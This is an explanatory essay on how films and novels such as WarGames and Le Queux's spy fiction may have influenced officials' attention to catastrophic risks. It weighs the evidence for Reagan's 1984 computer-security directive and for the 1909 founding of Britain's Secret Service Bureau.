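# How films and fiction have influenced officials' attention to catastrophic risk

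## What it takes to show that a film influenced an official

Writers on nuclear war, computer security, asteroids and epidemics often credit a particular film with a particular government decision. In the best-known case, from June 1983, President Ronald Reagan was meeting members of Congress about a new nuclear missile when he began to describe the plot of *WarGames*, a thriller he had watched the previous Saturday. In the film, a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Reagan then asked General John Vessey, the country's senior military officer, "Could something like this really happen?" Fifteen months later, Reagan signed a directive on computer security. The journalist Fred Kaplan opens *Dark Territory*, his history of cyber war, with the scene at the meeting.

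The story that a film led Reagan to sign a directive is harder to prove than to tell. The directive followed a question but need not have resulted from it, and Kaplan himself writes that specialists had been asking the same question since the late 1960s. The story is easy to tell because it has a famous man, a line of dialogue and a signed document, and because it suits what many people already thought of Reagan, a former actor. The Los Angeles Times article *Reagan's Decisive Image Deceiving, Author Says* includes his biographer Lou Cannon's recollection that Reagan once watched *The Sound of Music* instead of reading his briefing book on the eve of an economic summit.

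### Four terms

A *catastrophic risk* is a danger that could kill very large numbers of people or disable a society, whether or not it has happened before. Specialists often use a narrower definition. Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, describe the field's subject as hazards that are ruinous or terminal for the whole of humanity. The broader definition also includes a crippling attack on a country's computers, or an epidemic that kills millions but leaves most people alive. A 2022 US law requires the government to assess existential and global catastrophic risk (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *To prevent global catastrophe, governments must first admit there's a problem*).

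The *giggle factor* is the tendency of officials and journalists to laugh at a danger that sounds far-fetched, which hurts the reputation of whoever raises it. In an interview for Lyman's *'Giggle factor' is no laughing matter to scientists* (2003), Stefan Michalowski of the Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development called it "the biggest barrier we have" on asteroids. The head of NASA, Jim Bridenstine, was still using the phrase in 2019, and he told a conference on planetary defense that the subject was "not about Hollywood" (TheBlaze, *NASA chief*, 2019). A former civil servant interviewed by Nathan and Hyams looked forward to a time when one could tell a four-star general about work on existential risk without coming across as a "doomsday prepper".

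*Priming* happens when a story puts a danger in an official's mind, so that they ask about it or act on it. (Psychologists use the word more narrowly.) In *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner gives a reason to expect priming. He points out that there are few historical examples of world-ending events, and fewer still that involve new technology, so people rely on whatever vivid example comes readily to mind, often a fictional one. He thinks experts do this as well as ordinary citizens.

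*Discrediting* is the opposite effect, in which a danger loses credibility because it resembles a well-known story. It overlaps with the giggle factor, but officials can also laugh at a danger that no film has depicted. On the blog Duck of Minerva, the political scientist Charli Carpenter noted that some critics had accused the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons, of "Hollywood paranoia". The same film could prime one official and make another take the danger less seriously.

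### How a danger gets onto an official agenda

Most dangers never get officials' attention, and the most common reason may be lack of time. Between late 2019 and 2020, Nathan and Hyams interviewed sixteen people who dealt with artificial intelligence or biotechnology. Some were civil servants in the UK government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, and the rest worked in civil society and the private sector. One compared lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs". Others expected governments to act only after a disaster. Nathan and Hyams found the participants through personal contacts and do not claim that they represent policymakers in general. Still, if officials' attention is as limited as these people describe, a film has one advantage over a briefing paper, because a busy official may watch it for two uninterrupted hours outside work.

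A policy needs more than officials' attention. The usual account of what else it needs is the one political scientist John Kingdon published in 1984. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé 2026) summarizes it as three streams that run through government more or less independently. In the first, people recognize a situation as a problem that government should address. In the second, analysts and experts develop proposals, the strongest of which are technically sound and easy to carry out. The third is politics, including elections, interest groups and the public mood. A *policy window* is a short period when a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, making action possible. Because attention soon moves elsewhere, someone usually needs to have written the proposal before the window opens.

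Kingdon called the people who keep such proposals ready policy entrepreneurs, and defined them as "advocates for proposals or for the prominence of ideas" (quoted in Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*). Some are lobbyists with a public profile, and others are little-known researchers or officials. One person told Nathan and Hyams about helping a senior congressional aide change a small piece of language in a directive, which sent a significant amount of money to ethics research on one aspect of catastrophic risk. By this person's account, the member of Congress neither cared about the issue nor understood it. So the official whose viewing habits matter may well be an aide, and researchers who look only at presidents can miss a film's influence.

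Kingdon wrote that focusing events, such as crises or accidents, push an issue to the top of the agenda. A film is a weaker version of such an event, since nobody has died. Even real disasters often fail to open a policy window. Signé cites work by Thomas Birkland, who found in 1998 that the result depends on conditions already in place: whether the public is interested in the field, how clear the causes and harms are, and whether organized groups are ready to mobilize. Later scholars divided the policy window into two, one for getting a proposal onto the agenda and another for getting it adopted. A film might help get a proposal onto the agenda without helping it get adopted.

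Critics complain that Kingdon's account is flexible enough to describe almost any outcome, and have asked whether it yields testable hypotheses. This weakness matters particularly for claims about a film's influence, because with hindsight a writer can always find a policy window and link a film to it.

### Four questions

Political scientists have a method for checking claims about single cases, called process tracing. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, defines it as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence in light of the investigator's questions and hypotheses. James Mahoney, in an abstract that BetterEvaluation reproduces, lists three things it can help to establish: that a first event took place, that an outcome followed, and that the one caused the other. With films it pays to look separately at the official's reaction, and to split the causal step in two.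 That gives four questions:

1. Did the official see or read the work, and when?
2. Is there a record from the time of a reaction?
3. Can anyone trace the reaction to a decision?
4. Would the decision have come anyway, at that time and in that form?

Collier sorts evidence into four tests, according to what finding it or not finding it implies about a hypothesis. Failing a *hoop test* rules a hypothesis out, but passing one gives it little support. Finding a *smoking gun* confirms a hypothesis, while not finding one weakens it only somewhat. A *straw in the wind* makes a hypothesis slightly more or less likely. A *doubly decisive* test would confirm one explanation and eliminate the rest, though Collier cautions that social scientists seldom eliminate any explanation for good.

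**Seeing the work.** The first question is whether the official saw the film before acting. This is a hoop test, meaning that a claim of influence must pass it but isn't proved by passing. The Heritage Foundation's *Movie Nights with the Reagans*, a page about a memoir by the former Reagan aide Mark Weinberg, includes the question of how *WarGames* informed America's missile defense system. Reagan had announced his missile defense plan almost three months before he saw the film, so it could have strengthened his attachment to the plan but cannot have given him the idea.

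A dated entry in a viewing log or diary is strong evidence that an official watched a film. The Reagan Library has a list of the films the Reagans watched, with the date and place of each screening. Such lists have gaps, so a missing entry is only weak evidence that an official didn't see a film. Widescreenings' *When the Reagans screened 'Reds' at the White House* points out that the Reagan list has no entry for *The Day After*, the 1983 television film about nuclear war. Yet Reagan's diary, excerpted by Gizmodo, records that he watched a tape of it at Camp David on October 10 of that year. Where no log or diary exists, the claim that an official saw a film usually rests on the official's own word.

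Minutes, letters and diaries are valuable evidence of how an official reacted to a film because their writers did not yet know what would follow. Memory tends to simplify events afterwards. Accounts of the *WarGames* meeting differ even on basic details. The Los Angeles Times (1991) placed it two days after the screening, with several Democratic congressmen, while Kaplan places it four days after, with cabinet secretaries and sixteen members of Congress. Minutes would settle this small difference.

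The disagreement over what worried Reagan is more serious. In Kaplan's telling, he wanted to know whether someone could break into military computers. A recollection in The Washington Times (2018) describes him worrying about an accidental launch and links the film to missile defense. These concerns point to different policies. A record of an official's reaction therefore has to show what he or she took from the film, not only that he or she liked it.

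The best evidence that an official's reaction to a film led to a decision is a series of documents. It starts with a memo that orders a study and gives the film, or the question it prompted, as the reason, and continues through the working papers to the directive. A budget line can show that the decision had consequences and whether they lasted, but not why the official made it.

The order of events and a resemblance between film and policy are both weak evidence of influence. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) mentions a theory that Reagan took to missile defense because of a death ray in *Murder in the Air*, a 1940 film he starred in, and another that credits the glass domes in the Martian novels he read as a boy. The article does not endorse either theory. Reagan made about fifty features and watched hundreds more, so almost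 any policy would resemble something he had seen. New America also notes that lawmakers saw clips of *WarGames* in hearings on computer crime. This is solid evidence that somebody in Congress thought the film would persuade people, but it does not show whether the film had persuaded anyone.

The hardest of the four questions is the *counterfactual*: what would have happened, and when, if the official had never seen or read the story. It is hard because the evidence has to come from outside the episode. Useful records include studies, drafts and funding requests from before the screening. An official's later remark that he would never have thought of the danger otherwise is poor evidence, because he is guessing about his own past and may not have known what his staff were doing.

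On Kingdon's account, a film can have an effect only if a proposal is already waiting in some office, but that proposal is also a reason to doubt that the film was needed. It helps to know whether officials were already working on the proposal. If they had a draft in circulation and a date for signature, the film added little. If the report had been ignored for five years, a president's question after seeing the film may have revived it. The film and the earlier work can also both help explain a decision. In a 2019 addendum, Collier draws on Sherry Zaks, who showed that rival explanations do not always exclude one another. A film might bring forward a decision that was already coming, change its wording, or put a different agency in charge.

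### Which records deserve more trust

The same addendum recommends a Bayesian way of weighing evidence, which treats the strength of each item as a matter of degree. In its simplest form, the method compares how likely the evidence would be if the film had influenced the official with how likely it would be if the film had not. The ratio of the first probability to the second measures how much the evidence should change a reader's view. The ratio is high for a memo that names the film as its reason, because officials rarely write such memos when a film has not influenced them. It is close to one for a headline crediting the film, because editors like such stories whether or not they are true.

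The table lists evidence roughly from stronger to weaker, but the order can change with the question. A viewing log, for example, is excellent evidence for the first question and useless for the third.

| Kind of record | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes, memo or directive from the time that mentions the film | The reaction, and sometimes its link to a decision | Rare, and leaves the counterfactual open |
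| Diary entry or dated viewing log | Exposure; a diary may also record a reaction | Gaps; no view of what staff were doing |
| Directive or budget line with no mention of the film | That a decision happened, when, and on what scale | No evidence of motive |
| Interviews with many participants, compared with one another | The sequence of events and who was in the room | Hindsight |
| One person's recollection decades later | Leads worth checking | Memory bends toward the known outcome |
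| A film-maker's or publisher's claim | What the makers intended and whom they consulted | An interest in the answer |
| Press headline | How the story spread | Likely to appear either way |

Cannon's biography of Reagan belongs in the fourth row because he interviewed hundreds of administration officials and acquaintances, according to C-SPAN's *President Reagan*. The last row needs particular care because several articles can repeat the same source. TWZ's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously* treats the episode as the start of the US government's concern with cybersecurity, and MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan* jokes that readers can thank the film's star for the lack of accidental nuclear wars. Both rely on Kaplan's book for their accounts of the meeting, as does New America, so the three articles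 add very little to it, though MEL Magazine also interviewed the film's writers and people who attended the screening.

### Two selection biases

Even perfect records of the famous episodes would make films look more important than they were, because journalists and authors are much more likely to retell a decision that involves a film than one that came out of an interagency review. Writers may also add the fiction themselves. Carpenter observed in *Friday Nerd Blegging* that most of the science-fiction framing around killer robots came from the media and independent bloggers, and little from the organizations campaigning for a ban.

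The second bias is that films leave no record when they fail to influence anyone. The Reagan Library's list gives a rare glimpse of such films. Between July 16 and December 11, 1982, it has nineteen titles, including *Rocky III*, *Sophie's Choice* and *Gregory's Girl*, the last of which would be hard to link to any policy. Anyone estimating how often films influence presidents needs to include all nineteen in the denominator. Researchers have done little to supply such figures. In *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter (2016) remarked that scholars often assert a relationship between popular culture and policy but rarely examine it with observational data. In a study of public attitudes, Carpenter and Young suggested that films about evil machines may have no measurable effect outside a circle of fans.

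Discrediting leaves fewer written records than priming. A president who takes a film seriously may ask a question that somebody has to answer in writing. An official who dismisses a risk because it reminds them of a film leaves no record, and neither does an adviser who expects that reaction and doesn't raise the subject. Interviews like those of Nathan and Hyams pick up some of this. One of their participants said that talk of global catastrophic risk "scares" senior leaders and that policymakers who work on risk mitigation would see it as "too far out". The same participant thought the term "tail end risk mitigation" might be closer to ideas those policymakers already use.

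## Three views of what fiction does to official attention

People who agree that Reagan asked his question about *WarGames* disagree about what the film did. Some think stories like it get officials to take a neglected danger seriously. Others think the film was only the occasion for a decision caused by what the president already believed or what his staff had already drafted. Still others think fiction does harm, by giving officials a false picture of a danger or making the danger look silly. Few writers apply one of these views to every film, and a person can consistently hold two of them about the same film.

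### Fiction gets a neglected danger taken seriously

David Kirby, whose book *Lab Coats in Hollywood* examines the scientists who advise film-makers, has put this view most fully. He told MEL Magazine that many of these scientists take the work to scare the public into giving financial, political or scientific support to a cause. He calls this the *WarGames effect*, an idea he got from the film theorist Joel Black, who had cited *WarGames* as a case of film-makers scaring people into action. Kirby compares the scientists to the Ghost of Christmas Future in *A Christmas Carol*, who shows Scrooge a grim future that he can still prevent.

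Kirby's definition describes what the scientists intend, so a film can fit it without changing any policy. He thinks some of the scientists did succeed. On the podcast From the Crows' Nest, he argued that the public's attention is finite and that a big Hollywood film can direct it to an issue people would otherwise overlook. *WarGames* is not a very good example of the effect named after it, because its writers started with a character, a delinquent too clever for his own good, and looked for experts afterwards.

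Scientists who advise films also have something to gain. Kirby argues in *Science Consultants, Fictional Films, and Scientific Practice* that consultants use films to promote their research fields. They may still be right about the danger, but their claims about a film's success need checking. Amy Mainzer, an asteroid scientist who advised the comet comedy *Don't Look Up*, said in the Astronomy article *Astronomer Amy Mainzer spent hours chatting with Leonardo DiCaprio* that science fiction has "a really powerful role to play". She added that she had seen neither *Deep Impact* nor *Armageddon*.

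Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that no text or movie has had a more direct impact on US cybersecurity policy than *WarGames*. According to Bankston, Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had warned the Defense Department about computer intrusion for years, but the department had ignored him. Ware then advised the film's writers, Reagan watched the film, and the department heard the same warning from the president. Fred Kaplan likewise treats Reagan's question as the start of the work that led to the directive.

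Bankston's other large example is weaker as evidence about fiction. Writing for New America, he argued that science-fiction writers directly influenced Reagan's missile defense plan. Shortly after Reagan's election, the novelist Jerry Pournelle led a long weekend meeting of dozens of authors and aerospace experts at the home of his co-author, Larry Niven. The group sent reports to Reagan, and by Bankston's account Reagan used language from them in the 1983 speech that announced the plan. If so, Pournelle influenced the speech through the reports, as a policy entrepreneur in Kingdon's sense. Bankston doesn't claim that Reagan had read the novels.

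One proposed reason a film might draw officials' attention where a report has failed is *availability*. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people judge how common or likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. In their 1973 study, most participants thought that English words are more likely to begin with K than to have K as their third letter. The reverse is true, but it is easier to think of words by their first letter. A film supplies an example that comes to mind easily. Drezner points to research suggesting that people do not process fiction and non-fiction in fundamentally different ways, so the example may affect viewers' judgment even when they know it is fictional.

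Another is *absorption* in a narrative, which the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock call transportation. The story takes up a viewer's attention, feelings and mental imagery, and leaves little room for objections. Viewers absorbed in a film mostly don't stop to dispute it, as they could when reading a briefing paper. Kirby adds that a film can act as "virtual witnessing", in which viewers come away rather as if they had watched the event happen. A film also has to show one version of events, so where scientists still disagree, the audience sees only the version the film-makers chose.

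The last mechanism is that fiction makes a risk more acceptable for officials to discuss. Once millions of people have seen a film about an asteroid, an official who mentions asteroids is referring to something familiar and is less likely to seem eccentric. Kirby says the scientists who advised *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* hoped to reduce the giggle factor in this way.

These mechanisms would leave different evidence. If a film works through availability or absorption, the official or someone close to the official must have seen it, and the reaction should come soon afterwards. Permission requires only that the film have a large audience, so it could help an adviser whose minister has never heard of the film. The evidence for permission would be a change in who raises the subject and how colleagues respond.

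### The film was the occasion, not the cause

Mark Weinberg, a former Reagan aide who watched *WarGames* with the Reagans at Camp David, rejects the suggestion that films influenced Reagan's policy toward the Soviet Union and his efforts to get rid of nuclear weapons. He told MEL Magazine that this is "just not true", and that Reagan watched films for entertainment and had formed his opinions on both subjects well before any of the Camp David films came out.

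Weinberg's denial is narrower than it first appears. He also remembers *WarGames* as a sobering film and thinks it reinforced Reagan's commitment to removing the nuclear threat. He doesn't discuss computer security, where it's much less clear that Reagan already had an opinion. As a loyal former employee, he also has some reason to present Reagan as a man who made up his own mind.

A better argument for this view would rest on a proposal that officials had already prepared, rather than on the president's character. Erskine Childers's novel *The Riddle of the Sands* (1903) shows how easily an author can overlook such a proposal. In the novel, two amateur yachtsmen discover German preparations for an attack on Britain. Childers added a postscript welcoming a new national defence committee and a programme of naval rearmament, and implied that his book had forced the government to act. The apparent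 order of events supports his claim, but Morrison (2025), in *Staging the state of exception*, cites Childers's biographer Leonard Piper, who found that both measures were already under way. Morrison allows that the book may have helped to build public support for them.

Reagan could also repeat a story he liked without acting on it. Bankston describes him as a huge fan of *The Day the Earth Stood Still*, in which a visitor from space comes to a world at risk of nuclear war. Reagan often said in public that the United States and the Soviet Union would settle their differences if aliens invaded, which drove General Colin Powell crazy. He also raised the idea privately with Mikhail Gorbachev, who was baffled. Bankston names no decision that resulted from it.

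Both sides can cite Willis Ware's case. If he had been warning the Defense Department for years, then the expertise existed and any senior official who asked could have had an answer quickly, which suggests the film added little. Bankston replies that people at the highest levels of government only began talking about the problem because Reagan watched the film. The dispute therefore depends on whether someone else of comparable rank would have asked soon, and Ware's warnings and Reagan's question are weak evidence either way.

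### Fiction misleads or discredits

Critics of fiction's influence can accept nearly everything Kirby says about its power and still object to its effects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described one such effect, *good-story bias*, in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. He argued that because people get many of their ideas about the future from films and novels, the scenarios that feel realistic to them tend to be the ones that make good stories. Hardly anyone makes a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning, he pointed out, because it would be no fun to watch, even though this may be much more probable than an invasion that human heroes repel. On his account, people should most distrust their sense of what is plausible when it comes mainly from fiction.

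Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, extended the argument in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. *Fictional evidence* means treating the events of a story as if they showed how likely something is or how it would unfold. Yudkowsky argues that a story can't be a forecast, however careful its author, because a novelist has to pick one outcome, while a forecaster spreads probability over many. The novelist then adds details that make the story more convincing but less likely, since each is one more thing that has to come true.

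Yudkowsky thought that people make this error even when they know the story is invented. Someone who says that real AI won't be exactly like a film has still started from the film and adjusted, though nobody has given a reason to start there. The obvious reply is that an official has to start somewhere. Reagan asked a general about *WarGames* rather than treating it as evidence that teenagers could start a nuclear war. Fictional evidence does much less damage when an official asks someone who can find out the answer.

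Kirby's own research supports part of the critics' case. *Scientists on the set* finds that fictional film makes accurate and inaccurate science look equally natural, so an audience can't tell which parts the adviser got right. *The Planetary Report* criticizes *Deep Impact* and similar films for suggesting that one country could deal with an approaching object more or less by itself and at short notice. An official who believed this might fund rockets and neglect the telescopes needed to find the object years ahead.

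The complaint about distraction is more political. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI companies with cigarette companies, which met evidence of harm by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that the heads of AI companies do something new by warning that their own products might one day end civilization, and that they rely more on popular images from *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* than on facts. He thinks these warnings drew politicians away from documented problems, such as discrimination and deepfakes, when laws on those problems threatened the companies' profits. His evidence that profit was the motive is mostly the timing, and he thinks executives more likely noticed how well the story worked than agreed on a plan. Even if the warnings were useful to the companies, they could still be true.

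These objections are in tension with each other. Kayser-Bril thinks that fears shaped by film persuade politicians too well. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Drezner quotes, divided people worried about AI safety into those with potentially addressable concerns and those "who saw Terminator too many times", which implies that the film makes a worry easy to dismiss. The same images are unlikely to have both effects on one person at one time, so a critic should specify which people each claim describes.

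### Spy novels and the British secret service, 1906–1909

The founding of Britain's secret service is a good case for testing these views, because the committee that recommended it kept minutes and a novelist helped supply its evidence. The danger in the novels was a German invasion, a catastrophic risk in the broad sense.

Stories of this kind had a poor record. George Chesney wrote *The Battle of Dorking* (1871) to encourage readers to join the army's volunteer reserve, but Morrison cites the historian Christian Melby's finding that recruitment remained "disastrous". In the mid-1890s the novelist William Le Queux published "The Poisoned Bullet", in which France and Russia invade Britain. Field Marshal Lord Roberts, one of the country's most admired soldiers, endorsed the story with a call for compulsory military service, which the government did not introduce.

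A decade later they tried again with a different enemy. Alfred Harmsworth, the owner of the *Daily Mail*, paid for Le Queux and Roberts to spend four months touring southern and eastern England, looking for weak points. When they showed him the invasion route, he told them that the strategy might be faultless but would be "bad for circulation". He wanted the Germans to march through every sizeable town, because people there could buy the paper. This is an unusually literal case of good-story bias. "The Invasion of 1910" began running in the paper in March 1906, while men dressed as German soldiers paraded through London to advertise it. It added 80,000 to the paper's circulation and went through twenty-seven editions as a book. In the story, about a hundred German soldiers living unnoticed in London sabotage the country just before the invasion.

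The government didn't accept that the invasion itself could happen. In 1905 the Committee of Imperial Defence, the main defence planning body, had concluded that an invasion large enough to threaten Britain's independence was impossible. Hiley's *The Failure of British Espionage against Germany, 1907–1914* describes how, in June 1907, a group of strategists led by Charles à Court Repington, the military correspondent of *The Times*, took a memorandum to the opposition leader, Arthur Balfour, to win his support for another inquiry. The government held one, at which Roberts gave evidence, and in October 1908 it again found a surprise attack impossible. The serial may have helped reopen the question, though Repington's memorandum also did, and neither changed the official conclusion.

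Officials took the claim about spies much more seriously. As late as July 1908 Richard Haldane, the Secretary of State for War, told Parliament that there was "not the slightest evidence" of a large German spy network. Early in 1909 the *Weekly News* began to serialize Le Queux's *Spies of the Kaiser*, in which he claimed that there were more than five thousand German agents in Britain. The paper also offered readers £10 for accounts of their own encounters with spies. That March the prime minister, Herbert Asquith, appointed a sub-committee on foreign espionage, chaired by Haldane.

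The first witness, on March 30, was Colonel James Edmonds, who ran the small War Office section responsible for catching spies. He admitted that the police had never reported a case to the War Office, but he described an extensive German organization, much as Le Queux had. Knightley (1993), in *Early secret agents*, reports that Lord Esher, a member of the sub-committee, asked Edmonds whether he was worried about the large number of German waiters in the country. Knightley takes this as sarcasm. But Haldane said at the same meeting that it was "quite clear" that Germans were doing a great deal of reconnaissance in Britain.

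Before the next meeting, in April, the sub-committee asked Edmonds for a table of known cases. A typical entry came from "a well-known novelist", presumably Le Queux, who reported nearly running over a cyclist while motoring in a quiet lane between Portsmouth and Chichester. The cyclist had been looking at a map and making notes, and swore in German.

Accounts differ on where the other cases came from. Knightley writes that Le Queux gave Edmonds a list of fictional cases he had prepared for his book. Morrison says that much of the material consisted of letters from readers of the *Weekly News*, which Edmonds confirmed in later writing. Judy Marshall, who appears to be Edmonds's granddaughter, described another source in a letter to *The Independent*. She wrote that F. T. Jane, who founded a naval annual, had kidnapped a German in Portsmouth and left him in the Duke of Bedford's animal park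 at Woburn, and that the publicity brought in dozens of reports of suspicious Germans. If Morrison is right, the cases were real reports from people whom a novel and a cash prize had led to see spies, whereas Knightley's account implies that they were closer to fabrication.

The sub-committee concluded that the evidence "left no doubt" about an extensive system of German espionage. The Secret Service Bureau opened in October 1909 with a staff of two, Vernon Kell and Mansfield Cumming, and later split into MI5 and MI6.

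### How much historians credit the novels

The strongest claim comes from Routledge, whose description of its modern edition of *Spies of the Kaiser* gives the novel "a major part" in the formation of MI5. Le Queux made a similar claim in 1915, when he said the bureau was created because of evidence he had given the government. Both publisher and author had an interest in saying so, but the committee's file supports some of what they said. Morrison, who has read the file, argues that the 1906 serial created the political climate and the 1909 book supplied much of the evidence.

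In *MI6*, the official history of that service, Jeffery gives the novels a smaller role, writing that they reinforced widespread concerns about British vulnerability. General John Spencer Ewart, the director of military operations, and Edmonds were already convinced that German intelligence was targeting Britain. The sub-committee also had to consider how the army and navy obtained information from abroad, which they were doing badly. Officers had to deal in person with foreigners who offered secrets for sale, which was risky and embarrassing. When Ewart proposed a bureau in April, a smaller group drew up a plan in eight days. Two of the bureau's three tasks concerned foreign intelligence. It was to act as a screen between the ministries and people selling secrets, and to run an agent on the Continent. The third task was to find out about spies in Britain.

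Even that task was not new. Andrew's *The Origins of the Secret Service Bureau* begins its account of MI5 with a small counter-espionage section that the War Office set up in 1903. Andrew also shows that the novelist Le Queux was assuring readers that year that the British secret service was active and successful. Four years later, the War Office consoled itself that every foreign government believed Britain already had an efficient one. Spy fiction may have hidden the weakness of British intelligence for years before it helped to expose it.

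This evidence suggests that the armed services would have got some kind of foreign intelligence bureau without Le Queux, though perhaps later. The bureau's domestic half owes more to him, because his books and the letters they prompted helped a few convinced officers persuade a committee when the police had no evidence to show it.

They did so without necessarily convincing Haldane. In a 1909 letter he called the stories of German invasion plans "almost always ridiculous", but worried that public nervousness would stop the government from sending the army overseas in a war. The London Review of Books' *MI5 in the Great War* likewise describes him as giving in to popular outcry despite his misgivings. Morrison infers that he didn't believe in the spies either. That may be so, but the letter is mainly about invasion, and a minister could think an invasion absurd and still believe that Germans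 were sketching dockyards. Either way, fiction influenced him through the voters, so diary entries about novels would not have revealed its effect.

There was no army of spies. Morrison relies on the historian Thomas Boghardt, who found from German records that hardly any Germans living in Britain would agree to spy and those who did sent back little of value. In its first six months, the bureau treated the way a man held his carriage reins as evidence of guilt. In *The establishment of the Secret Service Bureau*, Andrew writes that most of the spies who alarmed officials in 1909 were imaginary, but that Kell later discovered, after some false leads, a real network working for German naval intelligence, which Andrew considers a significant threat. Andrew and Boghardt disagree about how dangerous these agents were, but neither thinks they were Le Queux's hidden saboteurs.

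### Where the views part

Four disagreements run through all of this.

1. Would the decision have come anyway? Bankston thinks computer security reached the top of government because of a film, while the argument from the drawer is that officials would have got there by another route. The 1909 case suggests putting the question to each part of a decision separately, since the two halves of the bureau may have different answers.

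2. Does the story or the viewer supply the lesson? Scientists who advise films are counting on the story to carry it. Weinberg's Reagan brings his own convictions and finds them confirmed. Roberts wanted compulsory military service from "The Invasion of 1910", and the government responded with a secret service. Britain did not adopt conscription until 1916, in the middle of a real war.

3. Does the story point at the right danger, and does the response last? Kirby's scientists believe they are pointing at a real one, while Bostrom's argument gives a reason to expect errors in a particular direction, toward dangers with villains and a fight. A response can outlive the error behind it. MI5 still exists, and so did the stricter Official Secrets Act of 1911, for which Edmonds had given the sub-committee a draft, long after anyone feared German waiters.

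4. Does resemblance to a film or novel lower a danger's credibility? Kirby expects a serious film to reduce the laughter, and Green's remark about *The Terminator* suggests that a famous one can cause it. Esher's question about the waiters shows that ridicule was available in 1909, but it didn't stop the committee. That may be because Haldane was more worried about the newspapers than about looking foolish.

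## Did WarGames cause Reagan's computer-security directive?

In *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (2016), Kaplan writes that films rarely influence public policy, but that *WarGames* directly influenced US policy on cyberattacks. By his account, Reagan watched the film on June 4, 1983, asked General Vessey about it on June 8, got an answer a week later, and signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145) on September 17, 1984. Kaplan based this account on interviews with participants and documents in the Reagan Library. Other records from the time confirm the screening, the June 8 meeting and the directive. His article quotes no document for the question, the answer or the claim that they led to the directive, so readers depend largely on what participants told him decades later.

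### The screening and the question

*The Daily Diary of President Ronald Reagan* (1983), a log of the president's movements kept by White House staff, records that the Reagans watched "War Games" at Camp David on June 4. It was their third film in three nights, after *Return of the Jedi* and *The Star Chamber*.

The Reagans saw WarGames because of a family friendship. Lawrence Lasker, one of the film's two writers, told MEL Magazine that they used to come to his parents' Saturday dinner parties when he was a boy. Shortly before the film opened, he saw Nancy Reagan in a motorcade on a Santa Monica freeway and signaled that he would call her. He arranged the screening with her office the next day. By this account, nobody chose the film to brief the president about computers.

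Mark Weinberg, who was in the room, remembers that everyone was quiet when the film ended, until Nancy Reagan asked, "Could that really happen?" The president's doctor said it could, because he had done it himself, but he meant the scene in which the hero uses the ring from a soda can to get a payphone to work. Weinberg thought she was asking about an accidental nuclear war, not about computer break-ins. According to Kaplan, the president asked nearly the same question four days later. He may have been repeating his wife's question, or someone may have misremembered which of them asked it.

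Back in Washington, Reagan met about arms control with a group of members of Congress and then a group of senators on Tuesday, June 7, and with the leaders of both parties on Wednesday, June 8, according to the log. Kaplan describes the Wednesday meeting. A memo by two White House aides, Turner and Oglesby's *Attendance at Meeting with the President* (1983), names seven senators and nine representatives who attended, which matches Kaplan's count of sixteen.

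The Democratic congressmen in the Los Angeles Times' *The Reagan Presidency* (1991) had backed the MX missile in exchange for Reagan's promise to pursue arms control, which makes that version sound more like one of the Tuesday meetings. Reagan may have recounted the plot more than once. Reagan's *Diary Entry* (1983) for June 8 supports Kaplan's date. It places the Joint Chiefs of Staff at a statement he made in the Rose Garden right after the meeting, so Vessey was probably close by.

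The same entry doesn't mention the film or computers. Reagan wrote about a senator who wanted faster work on laser defenses against missiles, "good meetings" with the congressional leaders, and a visit from the Philadelphia 76ers. His *Diary Entry* (1983) for the weekend of the screening covers his horse, a thunderstorm and cooking steak directly on hot coals, but not *WarGames*. That omission means little, since he left out *Return of the Jedi* as well. But New America writes that *WarGames* "freaked him out", and a passage of *Dark Territory* quoted by MEL Magazine says he couldn't get the film out of his mind. If it affected him that much, he might have mentioned it in his diary.

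The Los Angeles Times account is 25 years closer to the event than Kaplan's article, but it leaves out the parts that matter most for policy, the question to Vessey and the directive. In it, Reagan reads from his cue cards, puts them aside, brightens, and tells the congressmen about the film. "I don't understand these computers very well, but this young man obviously did," he says. The omission is weak evidence against Kaplan, because the article is about a president who preferred films to briefing books, and its writer had little reason to follow the story into computer policy. The accounts also differ on the audience's reaction. The congressmen are "fascinated" in the Los Angeles Times, but in Kaplan's article some lawmakers suppress smiles, which he attributes to Reagan's recent missile defense speech, which many people had dismissed as nutty.

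According to Kaplan, Vessey answered, "Mr. President, the problem is much worse than you think." A week after the question, on June 15, Reagan began the day in Albuquerque and returned to the White House by late afternoon. He then met his senior national security advisers, but the log does not list Vessey among them. The National Security Council (NSC) met the next morning, which would have been a natural occasion for Vessey to report. The log neither contradicts nor confirms Kaplan's account.

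The council had also met on June 10, two days after the question, to discuss the security of American nuclear installations. Reagan's *Diary Entry* (1983) for that day suggests that it met because a Democratic committee chairman, John Dingell, had been "trying for headlines on that subject", although the dates alone might make the meeting look like a result of the film.

### What the directive ordered

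The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), known as NSDD-145, begins by noting that telephone networks and computers were merging, so the old distinction between protecting messages and protecting machines had begun to disappear. Both kinds of system were "highly susceptible to interception, unauthorized electronic access" and similar methods. Foreign nations were already using these methods extensively, and terrorists and criminals could use them too.

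The directive required departments to secure every system that handled classified information. They also had to protect, in proportion to the threat, systems that held unclassified government information that could harm national security if disclosed. The government would only encourage, advise and, where appropriate, assist private companies.

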